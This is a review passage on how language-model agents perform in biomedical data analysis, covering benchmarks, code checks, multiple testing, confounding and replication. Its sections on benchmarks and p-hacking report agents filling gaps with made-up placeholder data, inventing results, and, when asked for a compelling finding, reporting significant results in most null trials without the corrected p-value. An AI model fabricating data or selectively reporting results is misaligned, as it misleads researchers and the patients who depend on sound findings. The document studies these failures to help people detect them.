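Predictions are easier to check than hazard ratios because the answers can be kept from the model until the end. DREAM challenges are public contests in which teams develop prediction models on one set of data and the organisers score them on another. *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on four tasks from past DREAM challenges. Two tasks were to predict how far a pregnancy had progressed, one from gene activity in blood and the other from chemical marks on DNA in the placenta. The other two were to predict preterm birth and early preterm birth from vaginal bacteria. For each task, the researchers prompted each language model once for R code and once for Python code, then ran the code it wrote.

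Only four of the eight models completed any task: o3-mini-high, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all now old. Across these four, the R code worked in 14 of 16 attempts and the Python code in 7 of 16. None of the Python programs completed the blood task, because they failed to download or read the data from a public archive. These crashes were at least obvious, and an agent that could see the error messages would probably have fixed many of them.

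On the placenta task, the best language-model code had a typical error of 1.12 weeks, compared with 1.24 for the winning human team and 2.5 for the median team. On the other three tasks, the best code was about level with the median team. For early preterm birth, it ran without errors but scored only 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, and its predictions would be of almost no use to a doctor. The winning team scored 0.92. The comparison wasn't equal, because some of the human teams had extra information about the patients or could submit several attempts and see their scores.

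GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 produced identical predictions on both pregnancy-dating tasks, as did three models on the preterm-birth tasks. The models presumably used the same standard methods, and Sarwal and colleagues worry that language models could narrow the range of methods researchers use.

Hidden test data can show whether an agent's program predicts admissions accurately in new patients. If it does, the predictions are useful whatever the formula contains. But if the hospital wants to know how much the variant near gene X changes the risk, this test isn't enough, because a program that adjusts for the wrong variable could predict well and still get the size of the effect wrong.

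### Newer benchmarks

Several groups have since tested stronger models on a wider range of analyses. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*) claim that their own system of agents has the highest score on BixBench, a set of 205 questions based on real biological studies. In BixBench3, from the company Edison Scientific, agents receive the raw data and methods from 20 published studies and must reproduce 138 data files, such as tables of gene activity (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026, *BixBench3*). The problems in OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro use simulated data with deliberate flaws, and the agent must choose the method (Li and Ho, 2026, *GeneBench-Pro*).

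| Benchmark | Highest reported score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench | 82.4% of questions | Kimi-K2.6 in Bioinfoysis, September 2026 |
| BixBench3 | 48% of files, averaged over studies | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
| GeneBench-Pro | 31.5% of problems | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, June 2026 |

The scores fall as the agent has to do more of the work, although the tests differ too much for a strict comparison. As with retrieval, the scores also depend on the software around the model. With GPT-5.4, Bioinfoysis scored 79.0% on BixBench, but 42.4% after its developers removed its library of written analysis procedures.

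Some of the reference answers in BixBench are doubtful. One question asks about the severity of COVID-19 in a trial of the BCG vaccine. According to Shao and colleagues, the code behind the official answer used each participant's worst adverse event of any kind, including reactions at the injection site. In another case, the file of chromosome lengths for the zebra finch was identical to the one for the jackdaw. People made these silent errors, and an agent that avoided them could lose marks. Shao and colleagues have published their list of disputed questions, but they used Bioinfoysis itself for part of the audit, so someone else should check the findings.

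Grading adds more uncertainty to BixBench scores. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) explains that, for open questions, a second language model compares the agent's answer with the reference answer. In the multiple-choice version, another model picks an option based on the agent's work. Two scores are comparable only if the developers used the same version and grading method.

BixBench3 avoids this by comparing files directly. Suppose an agent's table of gene activity scores 0.90 for including the right genes, 1.00 for the right samples and 0.85 for the values. The program multiplies these to get 0.77, which is below the pass mark of 0.80. Koch and colleagues chose that mark after experts rated 25 files. The files that kept the original meaning scored 0.80 on average. Some acceptable files probably scored less, so the benchmark may be a little too strict.

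Agents had the most trouble with large datasets, with an average score of 0.10 for studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data and about 0.36 for smaller ones. Files that needed three or more steps of analysis passed less often than those that needed one or two. The worst attempts were also more likely to contain synthetic or placeholder data, which the agent had made up to fill gaps. A table with made-up values can look complete, so a reviewer has to trace its contents back to the raw files.

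The typical problem in GeneBench-Pro has six points at which a plausible wrong choice changes the answer. An agent with an independent 80% chance of choosing correctly at each point would solve only 26% of such problems. Li and Ho found that models often detected a warning sign in the data but didn't change the analysis to address it. The geneticist Lex Flagel said in *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (OpenAI, 2026) that most of the agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data.

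One of the problems resembles the injection count at Moorfields. A patient's biomarker affects when a doctor starts treatment, and the treatment then changes the biomarker. GPT-5.5 used ordinary Cox regression, which can't handle this loop properly. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a method designed for it, which weights patients by how likely they were to start treatment. Newer models are getting better at such choices. OpenAI expects that models may solve nearly all of the problems by the end of 2026, though hospital data, unlike the simulations, often have no single correct answer.

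### A more restricted tool

AI-HOPE gives the language model less freedom. Yang and Velazquez-Villarreal (2025) designed it for researchers who want to combine clinical and genetic data without writing code. It runs a Llama 3 model on the researcher's own computer, so patient data can stay there. The user describes a group of patients in plain language, and the model turns the description into simple conditions with a variable, a comparison and a value, such as "age is greater than 30". The software then applies one of a limited set of statistical tests, chosen according to the types of variable.

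This makes it hard for the model to invent an unusual analysis, but the conditions can still be wrong. In one demonstration, the researchers compared mutations in the gene *TP53* between early and late colorectal cancer. They defined late cancer, stages III and IV, as tumours in categories T3 and T4, which describe how deeply a tumour has grown. But stage III requires spread to the lymph nodes or nearby tissue, and stage IV requires spread to distant organs. A T3 tumour that hasn't spread is stage II, so the late group probably included many patients with early cancer. AI-HOPE reported *TP53* mutations in 65.8% of the late group and 50.0% of the early group (p = 0.024).

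A second demonstration was meant to study patients who had received FOLFOX, a combination that includes fluorouracil, leucovorin and oxaliplatin. The condition selected records in which the drug was any one of the three, so as written it would also include someone who had received only fluorouracil.

Yang and Velazquez-Villarreal argue that agreement with earlier research supports AI-HOPE's accuracy, but a wrongly defined group can still give the expected result. AI-HOPE's conditions are short enough for a cancer specialist to read, and a specialist would probably notice both problems in a minute. The same mistakes would be harder to find in 300 lines of Python. AI-HOPE can also search every variable for associations, which raises the separate problem of selective reporting.

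### Checking the code

The first check is to compare the formula that the software actually fitted with the plan. A reviewer can print the formula and look for missing variables, extra variables and wrong units. An ordinary program can stop the analysis if the name of an excluded variable appears in the formula. That automatic check would have caught the injection count in all eight runs.

Filters need tests at their boundaries. For the study of disease Y, a reviewer could invent patients with 29, 30 and 31 days of follow-up and decide in advance that the last two belong in the cohort. If the code keeps only one, the inequality is wrong. Someone who knows the plan should write these tests, because an agent that misunderstood the rule could repeat the mistake in its test. It also helps to check that the code stops when given an empty or damaged file.

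The program should print the number of patients and rows after every step to catch another group of errors. If 4,000 patients become 9,500 rows when the agent adds a table of prescriptions, the extra rows may be legitimate, but the analysis must not count each row as a separate person. If the number of patients drops, the output should give the reason for each exclusion. At Moorfields, the unexplained 184 eyes and the additional 47,139 rows would both have stood out in this output.

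The plan should name the diagnostic tests and specify what happens if one fails. Suppose carriers of the variant have half the admission rate of non-carriers in the first year and the same rate afterwards. A single hazard ratio of 0.75 would describe neither period. A test for constant hazard ratios could detect the change, and the plan might then require separate estimates for the two periods. Without a rule set in advance, the agent could try several models and keep the one with the most attractive result.

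A reviewer can also use GeneBench-Pro's approach and test the code on artificial patients with a known effect. If the true hazard ratio is 0.80 and the code repeatedly returns 1.25, it has probably swapped carriers and non-carriers. This tests the calculation but can't show whether the hospital's real records are accurate.

The most thorough check is independent reimplementation, in which a second analyst writes new code from the plan without seeing the agent's version. The two should compare patient lists before results, because the Moorfields runs obtained nearly the right hazard ratio from the wrong cohort. When they disagree, they need to find the line of code responsible rather than average the answers. A second agent would cost less than a person but may share the first one's mistakes. An ambiguous plan can mislead even two careful people, so any sentence they read differently should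 be rewritten before either runs the analysis again.

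## How searching many hypotheses produces false patterns

An agent's code can follow its plan exactly and still produce a false finding. With the usual threshold of p = 0.05, about one in 20 tests of an effect that does not exist will look significant by chance. This mattered less when each analysis took a statistician several days. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports an agent run that fitted about 100 statistical models to one dataset in 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

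### The share of positive results that are true

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 genes for a link with disease Y, and 10 of them really have one. The tests have 80% power, which means they detect a real link 80% of the time, so the agent finds about 8 of the 10. It also gets a significant result for 5% of the other 990 genes, or about 50. Only 8 of its 58 positive results are true, which is 14%. In general,

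share true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × threshold)

The prior is the share of the tested hypotheses that are true, here 0.01.

Suppose a laboratory tests only 20 genes, chosen because of earlier experiments, and 4 of them have a real link. With the same power and threshold, it can expect 3.2 true results and 0.8 false ones, so 80% of its positive results are true. When analysis takes little effort, people can add unlikely candidates to the list, and each one lowers the prior probability that a gene on the list has a real link.

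Agents can also misjudge how likely a hypothesis is before it is tested. In an example from *BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an agent proposed that heavy metals cause diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Three searches for evidence of the link returned nothing. The agent took this as a sign that the idea was new and still called it plausible, but the searches could also have come back empty because negative results were never published.

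Independent replication removes most of the false results. If someone repeats all 58 positive tests in new patients, with the same power and threshold, about 6.4 of the 8 true results and 2.5 of the 50 false ones will pass. The share of positive results that are true rises to 72%. Running the same code on the same patients again would reproduce all 58.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 genes, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole search to at most 5%. The stricter threshold also reduces power, the chance of detecting a real link. A study with 80% power at 0.05 has only about 10% at 0.00005, so the agent would probably find just one of the ten real links.

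The GWAS threshold of 0.00000005 is a Bonferroni correction for about a million tests, roughly the number of independent common variants in people of European ancestry. It corrects for testing only one trait. An agent that tests a million variants against 500 traits makes 500 million comparisons, and the same correction would require a p-value below 0.0000000001.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates some false positives but limits the false discovery rate, their expected share among the accepted results. The software ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit:

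limit = (rank / number of tests) × tolerated rate

It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts that result and every one ranked above it. With ten tests and a tolerated rate of 5%, the top of the list might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 |

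The other five p-values are above 0.05. The procedure accepts the four smallest, including the one at rank 2, which is above its own limit. Bonferroni would accept only the smallest.

All these corrections depend on the true number of tests. If the agent ran 40 and left the 30 least promising out of its report, every limit should be a quarter as large, and only the top result would pass. A reader who sees only ten tests can't know this. Ahn recommends logging an agent's tool calls and their parameters, which would at least reveal the other 30.

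Even a complete log may not be enough. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, point out that these corrections assume someone fixed the list of tests before seeing the data. The list also has to include analyses the agent would have reported if the data had looked different. They gave GPT-6.1-Sol a well-known dataset on minimum wages and fast-food jobs. The agent counted 26 analyses and applied the Holm correction (slightly less strict than Bonferroni), which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When they shuffled the data and ran the agent 200 more times, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252, so the size of the correction depended on how long the agent searched.

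### Choices that the report leaves out

A report can mention one test of gene X when the agent ran dozens. In the hospital study of carriers, the agent could include all adults, leave out people with diabetes, or leave out anyone admitted in the past year. It could adjust for any combination of weight, smoking and other drugs. It could count first admissions, all admissions or deaths, over six months or a year. Three cohorts, eight sets of covariates and six endpoints make 144 analyses, most of them defensible.

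If no effect exists, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The 144 analyses use mostly the same patients, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 144 independent tests, but they are still much more likely than a single test to produce at least one false positive.

This can happen without any intention to mislead. Suppose the agent looks at the data, notices a difference among women over 60 and tests only that difference. It has run one test, but it would have run a different one if the difference had appeared in young men. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

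When a language model also produces the data, researchers must choose how to word the prompt. A researcher could revise the instructions for labelling trials until drugs with cell-type-specific targets did significantly better. Anyone who reran the final prompt would get similar labels, so the result would look reproducible. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before the analysis, doesn't stop them from trying out prompts in private first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not come out yet.

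### Do agents search for significance?

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three non-medical datasets. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or one of two Qwen3 models. All the agents had to estimate the same quantity, but they chose the covariates and the statistical model themselves. Their estimates often differed, sometimes in the direction of the effect.

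Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were encouraged to look for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An auditing agent rejected a third of all runs, and more than half of those in which agents were told to seek confirmation, for faults such as invented results. Among the runs it approved, support for the hypothesis still varied with the instructions.

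Some of the variation is random. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that repeated runs with identical settings gave different results, though only for one task and with models that could not revise their code.

Miao and colleagues gave agents an opinion but did not instruct them to find anything. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, studied four questions, two of them medical. One medical question was whether coffee affects health, which they studied using data from NHANES, a US survey that combines interviews, examinations and laboratory tests. The other was whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria is related to body weight. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one to report.

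Agents with opposing opinions got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. A reader would have struggled to notice this, because 137 of the 160 reported analyses passed a methods review by GPT-5.4. Panels of three human experts also reviewed a sample of 40 analyses. For 31 of those analyses, at least two of the three experts found no major error.

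Miao and colleagues propose the m-value to reveal this kind of selection. Agents with various opinions run many acceptable analyses of the same data, and the m-value is roughly the share whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one. For a question about immigration and support for welfare, the agents produced 4,392 such analyses. One human team's result was highly significant but had an m-value of only 0.03. A low m-value doesn't prove that a finding is false, because the unusual analysis may be the only one that handles a confounder properly.

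Newer models seem less influenced by opinions. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but found no such effect with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. They also simulated randomised trials of a job programme that had no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". The newer models did respond to this kind of pressure. A single test chosen in advance would have been significant about 5% of the time.

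| Model (2026) | Runs that reported p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Many of the reports mentioned a correction for multiple tests, but the agents never returned the corrected p-value as their main finding.

However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two AI research projects in which agents using Claude Opus 4.8 started with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are very few, but the contrast suggests that both the request and the model affect what agents report. A laboratory that asks for something compelling about gene X will probably get it, so it would do better to name the cohort, covariates and endpoint and ask for the result, whatever it is.

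For analyses that no one fixed in advance, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many random parts of the data. They compare how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis gives a small p-value and when it doesn't. With the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna had reported p = 0.025. It chose that analysis again in 12.6% of the favourable parts and 7.2% of the others, so the corrected p-value is

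(0.025 × 0.126) / (0.025 × 0.126 + 0.975 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043

In the simulated trials, this method reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to about 5%, but it required 640 reruns per analysis. With fewer reruns, it detected a moderate real effect in half the trials, while a test chosen in advance detected it in 79% and took less computation.

### Confounding in combined data

Corrections for multiple tests deal with chance. A confounded association is really there in the data, so it can pass any threshold.

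Ancestry is a well-known confounder in genetics, as in the earlier example of the north and south of a country. GWAS software normally adjusts for it, but an agent that writes its own comparison of carriers and non-carriers may omit the adjustment. Merging two biobanks can also reintroduce the confounding if one has more patients with Y and more people of a particular ancestry.

Biobanks depend on volunteers, who tend to be healthier than average. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 people, recruited 5.5% of those it invited. Fry and colleagues (2017) found that participants aged 70 to 74 died at roughly half the rate of people the same age in the general population. This selection of healthier people can distort associations between variables as well as averages.

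Suppose a variant has no effect on disease Y but makes people more sociable. Among 10,000 carriers and 10,000 non-carriers, 1,000 in each group have Y. Illness keeps most patients at home, so only 5% of them volunteer for a biobank, whether or not they carry the variant. Among healthy people, 10% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers volunteer. The biobank then has 50 patients among 950 carriers (5.3%) and 50 among 500 non-carriers (10%), so the variant seems to nearly halve the risk.

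In hospital records, the treatment a patient receives often depends on how ill they are, as with the injections at Moorfields. Suppose half the patients have severe disease, with a 40% risk of admission, and half have mild disease, with a 10% risk. Doctors give a drug that has no effect on admission to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The hospital will admit 34% of treated patients and 16% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to roughly double the risk. Bertran and colleagues cite research in which estimates for the same drug and outcome changed direction between databases and study designs.

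Heavily studied genes have the same advantage as heavily studied diseases in Open Targets. *TP53*, for instance, has published links to so many diseases that an agent that counts papers or graph connections will rank it highly for almost any disease. A fairer test would compare a candidate gene with genes that have a similar number of papers.

Finally, trials of the same drug, like trials that share a target, count for less than their number suggests. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 trials that cover only 50 drugs, with 20 trials each, and that outcomes of the same drug have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula gives the number of independent trials that each set of 20 is worth:

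20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

The 1,000 trials therefore carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. If the agent ignores this when it compares types of target that don't actually differ, it will find a "significant" difference more than half the time. An analysis can avoid this by using the drug as the unit of analysis, or the target if several drugs share one.

### Sequential tests in POPPER

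Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built POPPER, a system that lets agents choose their own tests while limiting false positives. It is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. A design agent proposes a test using the database's column names and the results of earlier tests. It can't see the data, so it can't choose a test based on the result it would produce. A language model then checks whether the test is relevant, and another agent writes the code and returns a p-value.

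POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when no effect exists. It multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10. The product is like what £1 becomes after a series of bets against the claim that there is no effect. If that claim is true, the chance of the £1 ever growing to £10 is at most one in ten, so the false positive rate stays at or below 10% however many tests POPPER runs. Ordinary p-values don't give this guarantee, because an agent that keeps testing until one falls below 0.05 will eventually get one even when no effect exists.

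In a published example, POPPER tested whether the gene *ZAP70* regulates interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The conversion was e = 0.5 / √p.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact between the proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that change *ZAP70* activity | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

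The test of variants that change *ZAP70* activity produced no p-value, and the published total implies that POPPER counted it as 0.5. The final product was well above 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of true ones on three sets of questions. Without the relevance check, it accepted 34% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 78%, even with the check. Nine computational biologists performed about as well as POPPER with Sonnet but took almost ten times as long. Both models are now old, and the two biological sets had only 20 true hypotheses each.

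The 10% guarantee holds only under four assumptions. If the main hypothesis is false, every effect being tested for must also be absent. Each p-value must be valid given the earlier results, and the model's training must be independent of the data. The decision to stop testing may depend only on the evidence so far.

Comparing gene activity across tissues probably violates the requirement about false hypotheses. *ZAP70* and the interleukin-2 gene are both active in T cells, so tissues with more T cells would show more of both even if neither gene affected the other. The measured error rates would not reveal this, because Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which removes confounded associations along with real ones. Independence from training is also doubtful for public resources such as the GWAS Catalog, since the model may have learned from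 papers about them.

The 10% limit also applies to each hypothesis separately. If a laboratory gave POPPER 1,000 hypotheses of which 10 were true, at 60% power it would accept 6 true hypotheses and as many as 99 false ones. The laboratory would need a far stricter limit or a way to control the false discovery rate across the whole list, which Huang and colleagues leave for future work.

### Formulaic papers from open datasets

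NHANES is free to download, and its files make it easy to choose one exposure and one disease and test whether they are associated. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *PLOS Biology*, found 341 papers that did this. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared between 1 January and 9 October 2024. Some used only certain survey years or groups of participants without a clear reason. When Suchak and colleagues applied a false discovery correction to 28 papers that each linked a single factor to depression, only 13 of the associations remained significant.

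The increase coincides with the spread of chatbots, although we can't tell from the timing alone which papers involved one. Paper mills, which sell authorship, can use the same template. In a later preprint, Spick and colleagues (2025) identified more than 400 NHANES papers that largely repeated earlier ones, and showed that chatbots could rewrite a published study well enough to pass plagiarism checks. Papers based on UK Biobank have multiplied too, even though researchers must apply for access and pay a fee.

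Correcting for multiple tests within one paper doesn't account for the tests in other papers. About 25,000 publications from 1975 to 2024 analysed SEER, a US cancer database, according to *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026). If each had tested one association that did not exist, about 1,250 would have found it significant at the 5% threshold. The same study tests AI agents as checkers of SEER papers by asking them whether a well-justified change to the analysis would reverse a paper's conclusion.

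In October 2025, *Science* reported that publishers including PLOS and Frontiers were cracking down on weak papers based on open health datasets. Frontiers journals commonly reject analyses of public databases if the findings lack validation in a separate group of patients or in the laboratory. The *Journal of Global Health* issued guidelines for such papers that address duplicate publication, misuse of statistics and inappropriate use of AI. Requiring separate data would eliminate most chance findings but do less about confounding, because a second survey of similar volunteers could easily reproduce the same false association.

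## Testing a finding on new data, in the laboratory and in patients

Suppose an agent reports that people whose gene X is less active get disease Y less often, and the result remains significant after every correction for multiple tests. It could still come from a software fault, the habits of one group of volunteers, or a confounder that would also affect a second survey. Each possibility needs its own test. The tests below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

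| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Negative control | The system finds patterns in any data | Whether the pattern exists outside these data |
| Held-out data | The pattern is an accident of the data searched | Whether it holds in other groups |
| Independent cohort of different ancestry | The pattern depends on one population or one team's measurements | Whether X is the cause |
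| Genetic tests of causation | Lifestyle, or the disease itself, explains the link with X | Whether changing X later in life helps |
| Laboratory experiment | Changing X does nothing to the relevant cells | Whether patients benefit |
| Prospective trial | The drug does nothing for patients like those enrolled | Other patients and longer use |

### Negative controls

In a negative control no real effect exists, so any effect the system finds is false. A laboratory can shuffle the column that shows who has disease Y, rerun the whole system and count the associations it reports. If the association between X and Y in the original data is stronger than the strongest one in each of 100 shuffled copies, chance alone would produce that result about once in 101 tries.

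As in the tests of POPPER, shuffling can't reveal confounding. To detect confounding, the laboratory needs an outcome that X could not plausibly affect, such as broken wrists. If carriers of the protective variant also have fewer broken wrists, they probably differ from non-carriers in some other way.

In the March 2026 preprint *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues used shuffled data to test their open-source agent of the same name. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each round (ten by default), it proposed hypotheses, wrote code and searched for papers. From 99 samples it produced a theory of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer of the plasma cells that develops through two milder stages. According to the theory, the cells lose their ability to cope with misfolded proteins, and the decisive change comes between the two milder stages.

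The researchers then gave the agent four hypotheses drawn from this work and two datasets of 162 samples each. One was a real cohort from the Mayo Clinic, and the other was a copy with the disease stages shuffled. The agent did not know that the stages in the copy had been shuffled. In the real data, it found support for three of the hypotheses and counted 6,653 differences in gene activity between stages, compared with 582 in the shuffled copy.

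The preprint is inconsistent about the shuffled copy. Its results section reports that the shuffled copy supported none of the three hypotheses, but its discussion says that some "remained statistically supported". The peer-reviewed version, *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, which *Nature Medicine* published on 16 November 2026, describes the signal as weaker in the shuffled data rather than absent.

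Even 582 is a lot. With random labels and a working correction for multiple tests, most of the ten possible pairs of the five disease stages should give no genes at all, but the agent found more than 50 in each of four pairs. One stage may have received unusual samples by chance. Because each stage is in four pairs, that could produce the whole excess. A mistake in the code could also produce it. Testing twenty shuffled copies of the data would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Roberts and colleagues describe only one.

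The agent rejected the hypothesis about the two milder stages because the step from healthy cells to the first stage was larger in both datasets. Roberts and colleagues see this as a sign that the agent follows the evidence, and they treat the agreement between the datasets as support for the new result. But the shuffled copy has no real stages, so if the same step is largest there, something other than biology, perhaps group sizes, may be producing the ranking.

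That hypothesis was also the most specific of the four. One of the three surviving hypotheses is only that many genes change during the disease. Another is about drug targets, but its two examples, BCMA and PSMB5, are already targets of approved myeloma drugs. The third rests partly on a correlation of −0.216 between disease stage and the activity of the gene *XBP1*, so stage accounts for about 5% of the variation in that activity.

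The agent noticed that the shuffled data looked poor but recommended processing them differently "to recover biological signal". The data contained no such signal, so a scientist who took the advice might have tried one method after another until a false one appeared.

### Held-out data

Held-out data can test a finding only if the system can't see them while it works. In a second OpenScientist study, the agent was asked to use blood proteins to predict how long people would live. It received data on all 500 people, aged 18 to 99, including the half used for testing. It was told to build a model on one half and maximise the model's concordance on the other. The protein model reached a concordance of 0.796, compared with 0.615 for a model that used only age and sex.

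The agent had access to both halves of the data throughout, so if it saw a poor score on the second half and adjusted the model, the second half became part of the training. The agent repeated the split 100 times, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky division, but every split used the same 500 people. The baseline's score of 0.615 also needs checking, because age usually predicts death well in a group aged 18 to 99, and a weak baseline makes any addition look impressive. The agent ran into a coding error in an early attempt at the baseline, although Roberts and colleagues say such errors did not materially affect the conclusions.

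An expert reviewer judged the model comparable with the best entries in a public competition that used the same data. In the preprint, however, this comparison used the agent's internal score rather than the competition's hidden set. In the journal version, Roberts and colleagues report that the model also predicted survival in a hidden evaluation cohort, which is much better evidence than results from repeatedly splitting the same data.

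People who write the prompts can also leak answers to the agent. In a third study, the agent analysed blood tests for Alzheimer's disease in 325 people who had also had brain scans. Over ten runs, it read blank cells as zeros, which turned missing scan results into negative ones. It also counted duplicate records as extra patients and used a cut-off from the literature instead of the study's own. The researchers fixed the instructions and the data each time. The final run's result then matched that of a human analysis: one blood marker, %p-tau217, was the best single indicator of the scan result.

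This agreement shows that the agent can carry out the analysis when given detailed instructions. It is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on a dataset that nobody had analysed, because the people correcting it knew the data and could recognise a wrong answer. The journal version avoids this problem with a blinded comparison, in which the agent and a human analyst worked separately on protein data from a plan fixed in advance, and their results agreed.

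These results don't give a failure rate, because the preprint presents only seven of the 29 topics that users explored with data. The seven were chosen mainly because users were engaged and experts had finished their evaluations, and someone who received a useless answer had less reason to finish evaluating it.

When testing the Virtual Biotech's link between cell-type-specific targets and success, holding out whole targets is safer than holding out trials at random, which would put trials of drugs against the same protein on both sides of the split. A better test would be to record the specificity score for every drug now in phase 1 and wait to see which drugs progress. Assuming half the drugs with broad targets progress, about 90 drugs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if "40% more likely" is a relative risk. If the 40% is an odds ratio, the test would need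 about 560 in each group.

### A second population

The next step is to test the finding in people whom a different team recruited and measured. The effect will usually be smaller, because an agent that searches thousands of variants picks out those that look strongest, partly through luck. If the variant near X seems to lower the odds of Y by 22% but really lowers them by 10%, a replication just large enough to detect 22% will probably fail, and the laboratory may wrongly drop X. The replication should therefore be large enough to detect an effect well below the first estimate.

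A cohort of different ancestry adds information because stretches of inherited DNA differ between populations. In the earlier example, a harmless marker picked up an effect of 0.096 because the causal variant, with an effect of 0.12, was present on 90% of chromosomes with the marker and 10% of those without. If the figures in another population are 60% and 40%, the marker's effect shrinks:

0.12 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.024

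The causal variant has the same effect in both populations, but an agent that checks only the marker will report a failed replication. The agent should examine the whole region around the marker. A variant that has the same effect in both populations is then a better candidate for the cause.

Some variants are common in only one population. Cohen and colleagues (2006), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that 2.6% of the Black participants in an American study carried variants that disable one copy of *PCSK9*. Compared with the other Black participants, carriers had 28% lower LDL cholesterol and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease. These variants are very rare in people of European ancestry, so an agent that searched only European biobanks could have missed some of the best human evidence for a target that later led to successful drugs.

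### Mendelian randomisation

A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. Mendelian randomisation uses this random inheritance as a substitute for a trial. People who inherit a variant that raises the level of protein X resemble trial patients assigned to a higher level of it, and they had the variant before they took up smoking or fell ill.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose each copy of the G allele near gene X raises the level of protein X by 0.4 standard deviations and the log odds of disease Y by 0.12. The estimated effect of the protein on the disease is

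0.12 / 0.4 = 0.30

or an odds ratio of 1.35 for each standard deviation. This is a causal estimate only under three assumptions:

- The variant really changes the level of protein X.
- Nothing else, such as ancestry, is linked to both the variant and the disease.
- The variant affects the disease only through protein X.

The first can fail because some variants change a protein's shape, so the laboratory's measuring kit binds it less well and the protein's level looks lower although it hasn't changed. The second is the problem of the north and the south again, which also arises when the protein and disease data come from different populations.

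No one can prove the third assumption, that the G allele affects the disease only through X, from the data. If the allele also raises the activity of a neighbouring gene, that gene may be responsible for the disease. Comparing several independent variants near X helps to check for this. If their ratios are 0.28, 0.30 and 0.33, an alternative route would have to distort all three by similar amounts. If one variant has a ratio of 0.90, it probably has some other effect.

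The method can provide evidence against a plausible drug target. In 2011 a large collaboration reported in the *BMJ* that each standard deviation increase in C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was associated with a 33% higher risk of heart disease. It found no higher risk when genetic variants produced the same difference (risk ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). The protein appears to accompany the causes of heart disease without being one, so a drug that only lowered it would probably not help.

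When the result is positive, its size can mislead. Inherited variants act from birth, while patients start taking a drug in middle age or later. In the FOURIER trial, published in 2017, people who already had cardiovascular disease received a PCSK9 inhibitor. The drug cut LDL cholesterol by 59%, about twice the difference in Cohen's carriers, but reduced cardiovascular events by only 15% over roughly two years. The genetic evidence had identified the right target and direction, but a trial planned around the 88% reduction in carriers would have enrolled far too few patients.

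### Colocalisation

Mendelian randomisation can wrongly suggest that a protein causes a disease when one variant changes the protein and a different, correlated variant nearby causes the disease. The usual colocalisation test for this problem compares five possibilities for a region of DNA: it affects neither trait, only the protein, only the disease, both through separate variants, or both through one shared variant.

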